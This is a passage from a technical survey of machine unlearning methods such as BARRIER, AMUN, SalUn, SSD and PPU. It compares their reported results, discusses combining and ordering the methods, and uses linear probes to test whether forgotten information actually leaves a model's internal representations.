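The aim is to let the response change inside the forget region and keep it fixed outside, which a linear layer can't fully do. BARRIER measures positions from the average forget activation, so changing the weight for one direction by δ changes the response at position z by δz. If the forget region runs from −1 to 1 and a protected range from 1 to 3, the response changes by at most δ in the first but by up to 3δ in the second. Miksa and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty also limits forgetting. In a test of forgetting a random 10% of CIFAR-10, accuracy on those images stayed at 99.5%,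 compared with 94.8% for a model retrained without them.

BARRIER works much better for whole classes. Miksa and colleagues used it with three forgetting losses to remove one CIFAR-10 class from a diffusion model that generates images of a requested class. The random-label loss trains the model to respond to the forgotten class as it would to another class. Gradient ascent increases the model's error on the forgotten class. Unconditional matching trains the model to respond as if nobody had requested a class.

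| Forgetting loss | Forgetting | Retained classes correct | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 95.2% | 98.6% | 12.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 99.0% | 20.3 |
| Unconditional matching | 100% | 90.0% | 31.9 |

Forgetting is the share of images generated for the forgotten class that an external classifier doesn't recognise as that class. The FID measures how far the generated images are from real ones, and lower is better. With the same type of protection, the choice of loss changed the FID by almost 20 points. Random labels produced the best images but slightly less forgetting. Each row shows the best result from a separate search over settings, so the differences don't come from the losses alone.

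Protecting the retained data matters about as much. Removing the penalty on the protected ranges while keeping random labels raised the FID from 12.0 to 17.8. Keeping the penalty but skipping the step that finds the main directions raised the FID to 22.5 and cut accuracy on the retained classes to 92.7%.

RAUL's experiments also separate the two choices. For forgetting 10% of CIFAR-10, the Average Gaps were:

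| Target | Weighted sum | UPGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Held-out average | 2.72 | 2.23 |

Changing the rule for combining gradients reduced the gap by 0.5 to 0.7 points, and changing the target reduced it by 0.3 to 0.5. These effects are similar in size and small compared with the variation between runs.

In some applications, even including a forgetting loss makes little difference. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, de Santana and Cordeiro (2026) trained ResNet-18 models on data with wrong labels and then used five methods to unlearn the mislabelled examples. Fine-tuning on the retained data was the version without a forgetting loss. The table shows test accuracy for three kinds of noise: CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels swapped between similar classes; Food-101N, a naturally noisy set of food photographs; and CIFAR-10 with 30% of the images replaced by unrelated ones.

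| Model | Similar classes swapped | Food-101N | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 89.4% | 71.3% | 95.1% |
| Retrained | 93.3% | 74.2% | 93.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.8% | 72.8% | 93.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 89.5% | 71.2% | 95.0% |
| Random labels | 92.4% | 73.1% | 90.5% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 72.9% | 91.9% |
| MUNBa | 92.2% | 72.8% | 92.7% |

In the first two columns, every method except gradient ascent comes within about half a point of plain fine-tuning. Forgetting losses helped more when the wrong labels depended on the content of the image. When 30% of CIFAR-100's labels were wrong in this way, random labelling reached 65.1% and fine-tuning 61.4%. MUNBa's clearest advantage came when 80% of CIFAR-10's labels had been randomised, where it reached 79.7%, about three points more than the next best method. But on Food-101N it took 91 minutes, compared with 41 for random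 labelling and 422 for retraining.

The last column shows a case where retraining is the wrong goal. The unrelated images had meaningless labels but still helped the network learn useful features, so removing them lowered accuracy. Gradient ascent did best there because it hardly changed the model.

de Santana and Cordeiro didn't measure forgetting directly, so their results show which methods repair a model's accuracy and not which ones remove the influence of the mislabelled examples. They also describe SalUn as using gradient ascent on the selected weights, which differs from the original method. That makes its close match with random labels weak evidence about SalUn's choice of weights.

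### Labels and untested combinations

The table lists what each framework needs as published.

| Framework | Forget labels | Retained data | Retain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UNSC | Yes | 256 images per class | Yes, to sort the images |
| Projected steps (Cai and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MUNBa | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RAUL | No | Yes, and optionally held-out images | Yes |
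| HAMU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BARRIER | Yes, to draw wrong labels | Optional | No |

Several label-free forgetting losses have worked in a weighted sum with a loss that protects retained data, including Bad Teacher's distillation and entropy maximisation in language models. RAUL adds evidence that such losses also work with Jacobian descent, using either the uniform target or the held-out average. De Santana and Cordeiro drew their random labels from all classes, which also avoids using the forget data's labels. BARRIER's unconditional matching needs no substitute label, but the developer still has to specify which class to forget.

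None of these experiments combined JiT's smoothness loss or the reconstruction loss of Label-Agnostic Forgetting with projection, Nash bargaining, UPGrad, HAMU or BARRIER. Loss-free SSD has no forgetting loss, so it can't be used in these frameworks directly.

JiT would be especially interesting to test with a retain loss, which would penalise its trivial solution of giving every image the same output. MUNBa might be a poor way to combine the two losses, though. Once the output around the forget examples is nearly flat, JiT's gradient may be mostly noise, and MUNBa would still scale it up to match the retain gradient.

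A developer without retain labels could replace the retain loss with distillation from the original model. This works in a weighted sum, but it causes a problem for methods that depend on the retain gradient, because the model starts out identical to its teacher and the distillation loss and its gradient are both zero. Projection therefore leaves the first forgetting step unchanged, and MUNBa's formula divides by zero. The retain gradient becomes informative only after the forgetting loss has begun to change the model's outputs on retained data.

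## Can two forgetting methods be used together?

Some pairs of methods are really a single method. Suppose a developer trains on a forget example with two cross-entropy losses, one with target y and weight a, the other with target y′ and weight b. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, the sum is a single cross-entropy loss, with weight a + b and the target

(ay + by′) / (a + b)

With ten classes, mixing a nearest-class label and a uniform target equally gives a soft target with 0.55 on the nearest class and 0.05 on each of the others. The developer could have trained on this target from the start. A mixture can't give any class more probability than the larger of the two targets does, so if both give the true class less than a retrained model would, every mixture does too.

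Gradient ascent on the true label fits the same formula with a negative weight. If the true label is "cat" and ascent gets a tenth of the weight given to the label "dog", the target is 1.11 for dog and −0.11 for cat. At equal weights, the predictions cancel and the loss becomes z_cat − z_dog, which has no minimum.

Two losses stay distinct if they apply to different inputs, or if one acts on the weights or representations instead of the output. Otherwise, a better choice of target could achieve whatever the second method adds.

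### Adding a weight mask

*AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) trains the model on two versions of each forget image, the original with its true label and an altered version with the model's wrong prediction as its label. An adversarial attack finds the altered version by searching close to the original, doubling the allowed distance until it finds an image that the model misclassifies.

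If the same image had both labels, the target would be 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog. With two slightly different images, the network can fit both labels by placing its decision boundary between the images, which lowers its confidence on the original image. In an ablation, putting the wrong labels on the original images harmed test accuracy more than putting them on slightly different images, especially without retained data.

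Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also combined AMUN with SalUn's mask, which limits training to the weights with the largest gradients on the forget examples. They used each method to make a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 forget random examples, with 27 runs per method. The table shows each method's Average Gap from retraining, in points.

| Method | 10% forgotten, with retained data | 50%, with retained data | 10%, forget set only | 50%, forget set only |
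|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 1.44 | 1.36 | 4.11 | 4.40 |
| AMUN | 0.62 | 0.33 | 1.94 | 2.51 |
| AMUN with SalUn's mask | 0.68 | 0.36 | 1.77 | 2.00 |

The mask helps only when the developer has no retained data. In the last column, about two-thirds of the improvement comes from retain and test accuracy, so the mask seems to provide some of the protection that retained data would otherwise give.

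Spartalis and colleagues report one test of LoTUS with the same mask, on a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny-ImageNet. The second column measures how far the model's outputs on the forget set are from the retrained model's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence.

| Method | Average Gap | Divergence (× 10⁴) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoTUS | 16.75 | 0.62 | 1.62 |
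| SalUn | 20.25 | 1.93 | 6.06 |
| LoTUS with SalUn's mask | 12.50 | 0.55 | 4.62 |

The combination cuts the gap by a quarter and the divergence by 11%. It also raises the time from 1.62 to 4.62 minutes, an increase of 185%, though Spartalis and colleagues give it as 162%. This is still much faster than retraining, which took 47 minutes.

Most of the extra three minutes probably goes into computing the mask, since SalUn also took 2.6 minutes longer than plain random relabelling. LoTUS could have trained for almost three times as long in the same total time, but that result isn't reported. Neither paper reports testing a random mask of the same size. In *Gradient Concentration*, such a mask worked as well as SalUn's for class forgetting, so the gains may come from training fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

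### Gradient ascent with noise

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* combines a loss with a direct change to the weights, and tests each part alone. It measures forgetting by fine-tuning the unlearned model on the forget set again and adding up its error after each epoch, so a larger total means slower relearning.

For a convex loss and gradient descent with a suitable step size, the paper proves that this delay is at most

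(λ₁ / λ_d) · (current forget loss − lowest possible forget loss)

Here λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest curvatures of the forget loss, and a large ratio makes training slow. The two factors suggest using gradient ascent, which raises the forget loss, and noise, which is supposed to raise the curvature ratio. Because the factors multiply, doubling both would quadruple the bound. But the bound is only an upper limit, so raising it doesn't necessarily increase the delay, and a neural network's loss isn't convex.

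The noise method trains on retained data and, at every step, also replaces the weights θ with

αθ + (1 − α) · (random initial weights)

This method never reads the forget set, so it needs labels only for the retained data. Each update adds little noise (α = 0.9999 on CIFAR-100), but the noise accumulates. When half the data remains, 100 epochs with batches of 128 is about 19,500 steps. If the update runs once per batch, only 0.9999^19,500, or 14%, of the original weights' contribution remains. The method therefore resembles gradual retraining, though retraining the ViT from scratch took 1,500 epochs.

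The table gives the Average Gap in points for forgetting a random half of the training data. All four versions train on retained data.

| Network and dataset | Retained data only | With gradient ascent | With noise | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 6.6 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| ViT, Tiny-ImageNet | 4.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
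| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 12.9 | 9.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Noise accounts for nearly all of the improvement in three of the four rows, and adding gradient ascent makes little difference. Across these tests and four more with 30% of the data forgotten, the combination scored within 0.3 points of the better of the two methods alone. The paper also concludes that combining them adds no benefit in classification.

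The same study tried both parts on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to stop it from producing nude images. One starting point was ESD, which needs no substitute label and trains the generator to respond to an unwanted prompt as if the prompt were empty. Adding gradient ascent to ESD only changes the target, because the averaging argument also holds for squared error. If a is the original response to the unwanted prompt and b is the response to an empty one, the combined target is 2b − a. Noise remains a separate method because it acts on the weights.

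| Method | FID on unrelated images | Images flagged as nude | Relearning delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.880 | 41.3% | 538 |
| ESD with gradient ascent | 0.515 | 41.5% | 527 |
| ESD with noise | 0.510 | 22.4% | 524 |
| ESD with both | 0.428 | 33.0% | 517 |

The combination gave the best image quality, but it removed less nudity than noise alone and had the shortest relearning delay. With SalUn as the starting point, the combination did slightly better on nudity than noise alone (25.0% against 27.2%), but the delay again fell, from 530 to 507. The shorter delays are the opposite of what the bound suggests, although the differences are small. The paper attributes this to relearning with Adam, a more elaborate optimiser than the gradient descent in the theory.

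### PPU as a second step

A developer can also finish running one method and then apply another. In *Pseudo-Probability Unlearning* (PPU), the first version of the *AdaProb* paper, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) propose PPU as a post-processing step for nearly any existing method. They tested it mainly after SCRUB, on a task they call bias removal, where the goal is the highest possible error on the forget set. For this task they skip PPU's matrix optimisation and set the forget targets directly, for example to a uniform distribution.

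The table shows the error on 100 forgotten images from one class.

| Dataset and network | Retrained | SCRUB | SCRUB, then PPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ALL-CNN | 25.7% | 29.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 29.7% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Lacuna-10, ALL-CNN | 0.7% | 1.7% | 88.1% |
| Lacuna-10, ResNet-18 | 1.0% | 4.7% | 100% |

Zhao and colleagues count these increases as improvements, but compared with retraining they are severe over-forgetting. This is clearest in the first row, where SCRUB was already within four points of the retrained model. PPU alone, with uniform targets, reached 95% in that setting, so the final result mostly comes from PPU, the second method.

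They also say that PPU raises the forget error by more than 50% while changing the retain error by less than 0.5%. Their tables contradict this. The retain error rose from 0% to 5.4% on Lacuna-10 with ResNet-18. When the task was to forget a whole CIFAR-10 class, SCRUB alone had already reached a forget error of 100%, so adding PPU to the ResNet could not raise it further and increased the retain error from 0.5% to 2.5%.

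Another test applied PPU after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. The forget error rose from 16% to 60% and the retain error from 2% to 2.5%, but Zhao and colleagues give no retrained result for comparison. The experiments don't test the privacy version of PPU as a second step. That version chooses a checkpoint during training and came close to retraining when used alone, so testing it would be more useful.

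### Why order matters

If the second method calculates something from the model's outputs, the first may have removed or distorted the signal it needs. This could happen, for example, when a developer trains the model to give uniform outputs on the forget set and then runs Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD).

If the original model gave the true class 0.91 and each of nine others 0.01, the loss gradient was −0.09 at the true logit and 0.01 at the others. With uniform outputs, these become −0.90 and 0.10, ten times as large. SSD squares its gradients, so the forget importances rise a hundredfold if the logits still depend on the weights in the same way. The stored importances for the full training data stay the same. A weight whose ratio of forget importance to full-data importance was 0.5 now has a ratio of 50. This is above the usual threshold of 10, so SSD cuts the weight to 2% of its size,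 and it could cut most of the network's weights in the same way.

Loss-free SSD (LFSSD) would fail in the opposite way if it used probabilities. Its gradients vanish for uniform predictions, so it would find almost no weights to shrink. Lanyon and colleagues describe a variant that divides each ratio by the largest one in its layer. Some weights would then always have high scores, but the ranking would depend on the tiny differences that remained. JiT's smoothness loss would also be close to zero if the outputs were already uniform around each forget example.

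The obvious remedy is to shrink the weights first and then train on a soft target, or to save the forget importances from the original model. These predictions follow from the formulas and still need to be tested experimentally.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested suppression followed by distillation in language models. They trained a small model on English and Korean and then suppressed its Korean. Two of their three suppression methods, entropy maximisation and RMU, don't use the next tokens of the forget text as targets. They then trained a second network, starting from random weights, to copy the suppressed model's outputs. The new network relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed model did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without Korean.

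Reversing the steps would defeat the purpose, because the new network would learn Korean from the original model and the developer would then have to suppress it there.

Distillation, the second step, also carries over flaws from the first. In an arithmetic test, the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Entropy maximisation left accuracy at 80% on the retained operations and 1.3% on the forgotten ones, compared with 62% and 6.8% for RMU. After distillation, the RMU version was also less resistant to relearning.

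Training a new network takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from the suppressed model's weights mixed with noise. This resembles the noise method above, but they add the noise only once and then repair the damage by distillation. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute.

### What a fair test needs

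Two methods that each match retraining when used alone can forget too much when combined. If the original model classifies 100% of the forget set correctly and the retrained model 94%, two methods that each remove six points might together leave 88%. The developer has to tune the pair again and, for a fair comparison, give each method alone the same number of tuning runs.

*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on an unlearning competition, raises this question for methods that have an erase phase followed by a repair phase. It tests replacing one method's plain fine-tuning on retained data with another method's repair loss, keeping the number of epochs and everything else the same. The original two phases may have adapted to each other, and the report says that retuning both phases after the swap should give better results. The same question applies to LAF+R, which adds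 supervised repair to Label-Agnostic Forgetting without a test of the repair alone.

*Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) tests, with strict controls, whether perturbations calculated from an influence function give AMUN's adversarial search a better starting point. All versions used the same adversarial labels, objective, unlearning updates and data order, and the total time included calculating the perturbations.

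The new starting point had no distinct benefit. Its attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time after one, three or five steps, the same rate as when a simple one-step attack was the starting point. AMUN's standard start reached about 100%. The new starting point also failed the study's test of matched quality on all three random seeds. Giving standard AMUN fewer search steps saved far more time. The full method took 415 seconds, the three-step version took 194 and the one-step version took 184.

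For a pair that includes a label-free method, a fair comparison would include:

- each method alone, tuned as carefully as the pair
- the better method alone, with as much computing time as the pair
- both orders, if the methods run one after the other
- a random mask of the same size, if one method selects weights
- several trained models, each with a retrained reference

One untested pair that looks worth trying combines a label-free version of SalUn's mask with a target that is either uniform or the average output on held-out images. The mask could rank weights by the gradient of the squared output norm instead of the gradient of the loss. For confident predictions the two gradients are nearly proportional, so this mask should select similar weights to SalUn's.

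Another proposal is to apply LFSSD and then train on a soft target, to correct cases where shrinking weights makes the model forget too much, as happened with the CIFAR-20 baby subclass. Training on the original model's outputs for the same baby pictures could raise accuracy again, but it could also restore what LFSSD had removed. Using average outputs on held-out pictures of other people as the target would avoid this, though the developer would need labels or a similarity measure to find suitable pictures.

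JiT could also come before AMUN. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues derive a bound on AMUN's distance from the retrained weights that contains the product Lδ, where L limits how fast the output changes with the input and δ is the distance between the original image and the altered one. JiT is meant to lower L around forget examples. But the attack has to alter an image more to change a smoother model's prediction, so δ rises and the product may not shrink.

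AMUN does at least work on smooth networks. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues limited L in a ResNet-18 during its original training, then used AMUN to remove 10% of CIFAR-10 without any retained data. A membership attack that tried to tell forgotten images from test images scored 49.6% on the AMUN model and 50.0% on the retrained model. Test accuracy was 87.6% after AMUN and 89.0% after retraining.

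## Do these methods remove information or only change the output?

Accuracy and most membership attacks depend only on a model's outputs, so changing the last layer can be enough to pass both tests, even if the earlier layers still separate the forgotten images from the others.

For example, suppose a small classifier turns each image into two numbers and scores three classes by taking the dot product of those numbers with a weight vector for each class. The weight vectors are (1, 0) for cat, (−0.5, 0.87) for dog and (−0.5, −0.87) for truck. Suppose also that training has reached neural collapse, so that the two numbers for a typical image equal its class's weight vector. A typical cat image then gets logits of 1 for cat, −0.5 for dog and −0.5 for truck.

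If unlearning replaces the cat vector with (−1, 0), the cat logit becomes −1 and the model no longer predicts "cat" for this image. A dog image's logits change from −0.5, 1 and −0.5 to 0.5, 1 and −0.5, so the model still classifies it as a dog. The cat image's probabilities also become more even (0.23, 0.38 and 0.38 instead of 0.69, 0.15 and 0.15), so an attack based on entropy is more likely to classify the image as unseen. But the representations have not changed, and anyone who restores the old vector can recover the class.

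*An Illusion of Unlearning?* derives nearly the same solution for gradient ascent combined with a retain loss. If the original model has reached neural collapse and the representations stay fixed, the best weight vector for the forgotten class points in the opposite direction to that class's average representation.

Its experiments confirm that changing the last layer is enough to pass an accuracy test. After random relabelling of one CIFAR-10 class, updating the whole of a ResNet-18 gave 0% accuracy on that class and 92.9% on the others. Updating only the last layer gave 0% and 93.4%, although the representations remained identical to the original model's.

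### What a new last layer can recover

A linear probe tests what the representations still contain. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* freezes everything before the last layer, trains a new last layer on the full training set with its true labels, and measures accuracy on test images of the forgotten classes. The table shows results for ResNets, averaged over five to ten choices of classes to forget. NegGrad+ is gradient ascent with a retain loss. SVD looks for activation directions that distinguish the forgotten class and suppresses them in the weights.

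| Model | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-100, one class | CIFAR-100, ten classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| Retrained | 77.4% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 30.4% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 72.1% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 72.7% | 56.5% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 62.3% | 54.7% |
| SVD | 61.8% | 67.0% | 74.1% | 63.6% |

The random-label and SalUn models classified at most 3.4% of these images correctly with their own last layers, but a new last layer recovered most of the original accuracy.

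The retrained model has never seen the forgotten class, yet a probe on its CIFAR-10 representations recognises 77.4% of that class's images, because features learned from the other nine classes are also useful for the tenth. A high probe score therefore doesn't prove that a model retains information from the forgotten images. A fairer measure is how far a method moves the score from the original model's towards the retrained model's. Random relabelling closes 1.5 points of the 16.7-point gap between them on CIFAR-10 and about 8 of 36 points on Tiny-ImageNet.

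For single CIFAR-100 classes, the retrained model scores higher than the original, so the comparison doesn't work. The scores also vary a lot between these classes.

On CIFAR-10, NegGrad+ and SVD remove more information than random labels do, and leave less of it than the retrained model has. But SVD doesn't scale well. When it was used to forget ten CIFAR-100 classes, the unlearned model's own outputs were still correct for 55.6% of the images it was meant to forget.

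The test is uninformative for networks with broad pretraining. When both models started from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, the probe recognised 97.7% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class in the retrained model and 98.2% in the original. The pretrained network could presumably separate the class from the others before it was trained on any CIFAR-10 images.

Random relabelling can leave information in the model that it should remove, and it can also remove features that a retrained model would keep, as Dolgova and colleagues' feature analysis showed.

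### Pseudo-labels and feature-based methods on ImageNet

In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) ran a much larger test, removing 100 random classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their baselines include random wrong labels and UNSC's labelling rule, which picks the most probable of the classes to be retained. They ran both of these, and SalUn, without retained data.

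Three other baselines act on the representations and do use retained data. DUCK moves the representation of each forget image towards the centre of the nearest wrong class, so it resembles nearest-class labelling applied to representations. SCAR does something similar with a different distance measure. Contrastive unlearning pushes the representations of forget and retained images apart.

Kim and colleagues compare two networks' features using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA computes how similar each pair of images is within each network, then measures how well the two sets of similarities agree, with 100% for a perfect match. They compute it on three other image collections: household objects, birds, and a mixture of photographs and drawings. The feature column below averages the three. The overall score combines closeness to the retrained model in accuracy and in features, with 1 as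 the best value.

| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Feature similarity to retrained model | Overall score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 80.1% | 84.6% | – | – |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 76.0% | 100% | 1.00 | 4,667 |
| Random labels | 6.3% | 14.3% | 5.6% | 0.06 | 25 |
| SalUn | 10.4% | 19.7% | 8.7% | 0.09 | 34 |
| Nearest-class labels | 1.0% | 79.5% | 86.9% | 0.89 | 30 |
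| DUCK | 0.9% | 74.6% | 86.3% | 0.90 | 914 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 2.1% | 73.9% | 79.2% | 0.84 | 568 |
| SCAR | 4.2% | 80.5% | 66.1% | 0.74 | 567 |

Nearest-class labels nearly tie with DUCK, which is ahead by 0.01, and they beat the other two feature-based methods. They also take a thirtieth of DUCK's time. Kim and colleagues call pseudo-labelling the best method, despite DUCK's small lead in their table. Random labels and SalUn come last by a wide margin, but the test is harsh on them because both normally train on retained data too, and without it they badly damaged the network.

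However, removing information raises the overall score only slightly. The original model's features are already 84.6% similar to the retrained model's, since 900 of the 1,000 classes are the same. The untouched original would get 0.81 under the formula for the feature half of the score, compared with 0.84 for nearest-class labels and 0.85 for DUCK.

Another measurement confirms that nearest-class labelling hardly changes the features. Images from the other collections were classified by their five nearest neighbours in the representation. Accuracy on birds was 43.4% with the original model's features, 43.3% after nearest-class labelling and 36.9% with the retrained model's features.

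Kim and colleagues attribute this to shortcut learning, in which training adjusts the last layer because that reduces the loss more easily than reorganising the features. All of the methods they tested left features more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's.

A harder version of the test removed the 100 ImageNet classes most similar to the bird collection, leaving few similar classes to learn from. The retrained model's nearest-neighbour accuracy on birds fell to 23.9%. Accuracy was 37.3% after nearest-class labelling and 33.6% after DUCK, so labelling closed about a third of the gap between the original and retrained models, and DUCK closed about half.

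Their forget accuracies suggest the opposite order, with 0.7% for labelling and 6.8% for DUCK. Contrastive unlearning overshot, with a nearest-neighbour score of 13.7%. It also damaged the model badly, leaving retain accuracy at 43.4%, compared with 74.9% after retraining.

The membership attack did not help distinguish these methods. In the random-class experiment, it classified 99% of the forget set as unseen after nearest-class labelling and 98% after gradient ascent, which had cut accuracy on the retain set to 11.4%. Kim and colleagues consider such attacks better suited to testing the deletion of single examples than of whole classes.

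### Tying the last layer to the features

If the last layer offers a shortcut, one remedy is to stop training from changing it freely. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* proposes a class-mean features (CMF) classifier, which works with most existing forgetting losses:

1. Compute the average representation of each class, including the forgotten one.
2. Subtract the overall average and scale each result to length 1. Use these vectors as the last layer's weights, and freeze them.
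3. Train the rest of the network for one epoch with the chosen loss, such as random relabelling.
4. Recompute the last layer from the new representations and repeat.

The cat vector now always points towards the cats, so the model can only forget them by mixing their representations with those of other classes, not by turning the vector away. The method needs the true labels of both the forget set and the retain set to compute the averages.

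The table shows results for one CIFAR-10 class. UNSIR trains the model on noise optimised to raise the error on the forgotten class, then repairs it with retained data.

| Model | Forget accuracy, own output | Forget accuracy, new probe | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0% | 77.4% | 94.7% |
| Random labels | 0.0% | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| Random labels with CMF | 80.7% | 85.7% | 94.3% |
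| SalUn | 0.0% | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| SalUn with CMF | 78.1% | 84.7% | 94.3% |
| UNSIR with CMF | 12.9% | 31.2% | 91.8% |

CMF reduces what a probe can recover, but the random-label model with CMF still correctly labels four out of five examples from the forgotten class. It therefore fails the ordinary test of forget accuracy, which the model with random labels alone passes. For class forgetting, a developer could then delete the class's output, which would bring forget accuracy to zero without changing the features.

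The paper also states that CMF consistently brings probe accuracy well below the retrained model's, but for random labels and SalUn this is true in only two of the six ResNet settings, both with a single class to forget. UNSIR with CMF reaches 31.2%, far below the retrained model's 77.4%. The paper counts this as a success, but if the goal is to match retraining, it is over-forgetting inside the network, because a model retrained without the class would keep more useful features.

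### Bad Teacher and the tabular data

Both studies removed whole classes. *RULER* removes random records (1%, 5% or 10% of the training data) from small networks trained on ten tabular datasets, with ten random seeds each. It tests gradient ascent, NegGrad+, fine-tuning on retained data and SCRUB, and separately a simplified Bad Teacher. On average, all five methods pass the output tests, and membership attacks perform within five points of chance.

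Its main measure, M₂, compares each record's representation in the unlearned model with the same record's representation in the retrained model, using cosine similarity. It then takes

M₂ = (average similarity over forgotten records) − (median similarity over retained records)

A negative M₂ means that the two models agree less on the forgotten records than on the retained ones. M₂ was negative for the four main methods at all three forget-set sizes, and significantly so in 10 of the 12 cases. It was also significantly negative for Bad Teacher at every size. With a 10% forget set, M₂ was −0.0048 for Bad Teacher and about −0.002 for the four main methods.

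These differences are tiny, and part of them may come from subtracting a median from an average. Suppose three forgotten and three retained records both have similarities of 0.96, 0.99 and 1.00. The two groups are identical, but M₂ is −0.007 because the lowest value pulls down the average but not the median. When *RULER* used averages for both groups, only 3 of the 12 results for the four main methods stayed significant, and 5 changed sign.

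As a check, the paper also computes M₂ between pairs of retrained models and gets values around zero. However, the models in those pairs used different random seeds, while the main comparison requires models that share a seed. Training in small batches instead of on all the data at once made M₂ positive for three of the four methods.

*RULER* therefore gives weaker evidence of leftover information than its significance tests suggest. Its result for Bad Teacher also comes from a modified version, which maintains performance on retained data by training on true labels instead of using the original method's second teacher.

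### The label-free methods nobody probed

None of the three studies tested loss-free SSD, JiT or Label-Agnostic Forgetting, so they include no probe or feature comparison for the methods designed to work without labels. They did test a few baselines that don't use the forget set's labels, namely Bad Teacher, SCRUB and plain fine-tuning on retained data.

How these methods work gives some idea of what a probe might find. Label-Agnostic Forgetting freezes the classifier and changes only the extractor, so it can't rely on editing the last layer. The information may still remain, because the features of the forgotten images could move together as one cluster that a new classifier would easily find. Loss-free SSD can shrink weights in any layer, so its effect on the features would depend on which weights it selects. JiT's loss applies to the output, and a network could reduce it largely by changing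 the last layer. Training a linear probe on each method's features, and on a retrained model's for comparison, would settle these questions with little effort.

### Repeated requests

Even if a method handles one request well, a deployed model may receive many. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, applied five methods to long sequences of requests: fine-tuning, NegGrad+, random labels, SalUn and MUNBa. Each request covered either a random 1% of the training data or one class. Two things went wrong on Tiny-ImageNet with VGG-16:

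- Later requests had less effect. With random data, forget accuracy on the last request was on average about 33.2% higher than when the same method handled a single request.
- Forgotten classes came back. Random labels and SalUn handled each new class fairly well, but the models later recognised many of the earlier ones again. With SalUn, this happened to most of the classes removed between about the 35th and the 60th request.

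The second finding is the stronger evidence, because a model should score near zero on a removed class. For randomly chosen data, a lower score isn't always better, and Shi and colleagues don't compare their results with retrained models. Random relabelling made the model forget too much in Yu and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet test, so some of the later rise in score could bring the model closer to the right level.

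On CIFAR-100 with another network, random labels and SalUn showed the same failures, but MUNBa didn't, because it had caused almost no forgetting.

Shi and colleagues explain both failures with a linear model and squared loss. One unlearning step multiplies the weights θ by a matrix and adds a constant:

θₜ = (I + M_F − λM_R) θₜ₋₁ + constant

M_F and M_R measure how strongly the forget and retain data depend on each direction in weight space, and λ is the weight of the retain loss. If successive forget sets share a direction in which M_F exceeds λM_R by at least ρ, the weights' component in that direction grows by a factor of at least 1 + ρ with each request. With ρ = 0.1, fifty requests multiply it by at least 117. Training can keep the weights bounded only by avoiding that direction, which makes later requests less effective, or by moving back along it, which can undo earlier unlearning.

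This argument fits gradient ascent but not random labels, although Shi and colleagues apply it to both. With random labels, the model minimises a squared loss on the forget set instead of maximising one, so the sign of M_F becomes negative. With small steps, the matrix then shrinks the weights instead of expanding them. The theory doesn't explain why random labels and SalUn in particular bring classes back.

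A simpler possible cause is that the random labels include classes the model has already forgotten, so each new unlearning request trains some images towards those classes.

Measurements of the weights are consistent with a loss of flexibility. As unlearning requests accumulated, the weight updates became smaller, and a shrinking share of each update lay along the main direction of all updates. The second trend partly follows from how that direction is calculated, because the largest updates came early and mostly determine it.

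SSD's forgetting was also incomplete after repeated unlearning requests in some of Muizz and colleagues' tests, so the problem isn't limited to methods that train on a loss.

### When changed outputs are enough

Some uses of unlearning don't require removing information from the model's inner layers. Besides privacy, *An Illusion of Unlearning?* lists purposes such as correcting a model trained on wrong data and dropping a class from a classifier. If a shop stops selling a product, its image classifier only has to stop predicting that product, and a medical model trained on mislabelled scans only has to make better predictions.

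*RULER* does not show how users who can only send queries and see predictions could exploit the differences it found. When only the outputs matter and the request is to forget a whole class, setting that class's logit to zero may be enough, as it was in Muizz and colleagues' accuracy tests.

Changed outputs are not enough in other cases:

- **Published weights.** Anyone with the weights and a few labelled images can train a new last layer. Experiments on relearning delay and on the hidden states of language models point to the same risk.
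- **Shared representations.** Some services return a model's internal representation of an image, for example for search or for training another model. *RULER* warns that such representations could reveal who was in the training data. It trained a ResNet-18 to classify faces by gender and removed all photographs of certain people, and neither gradient ascent nor fine-tuning changed the layout of their representations much.
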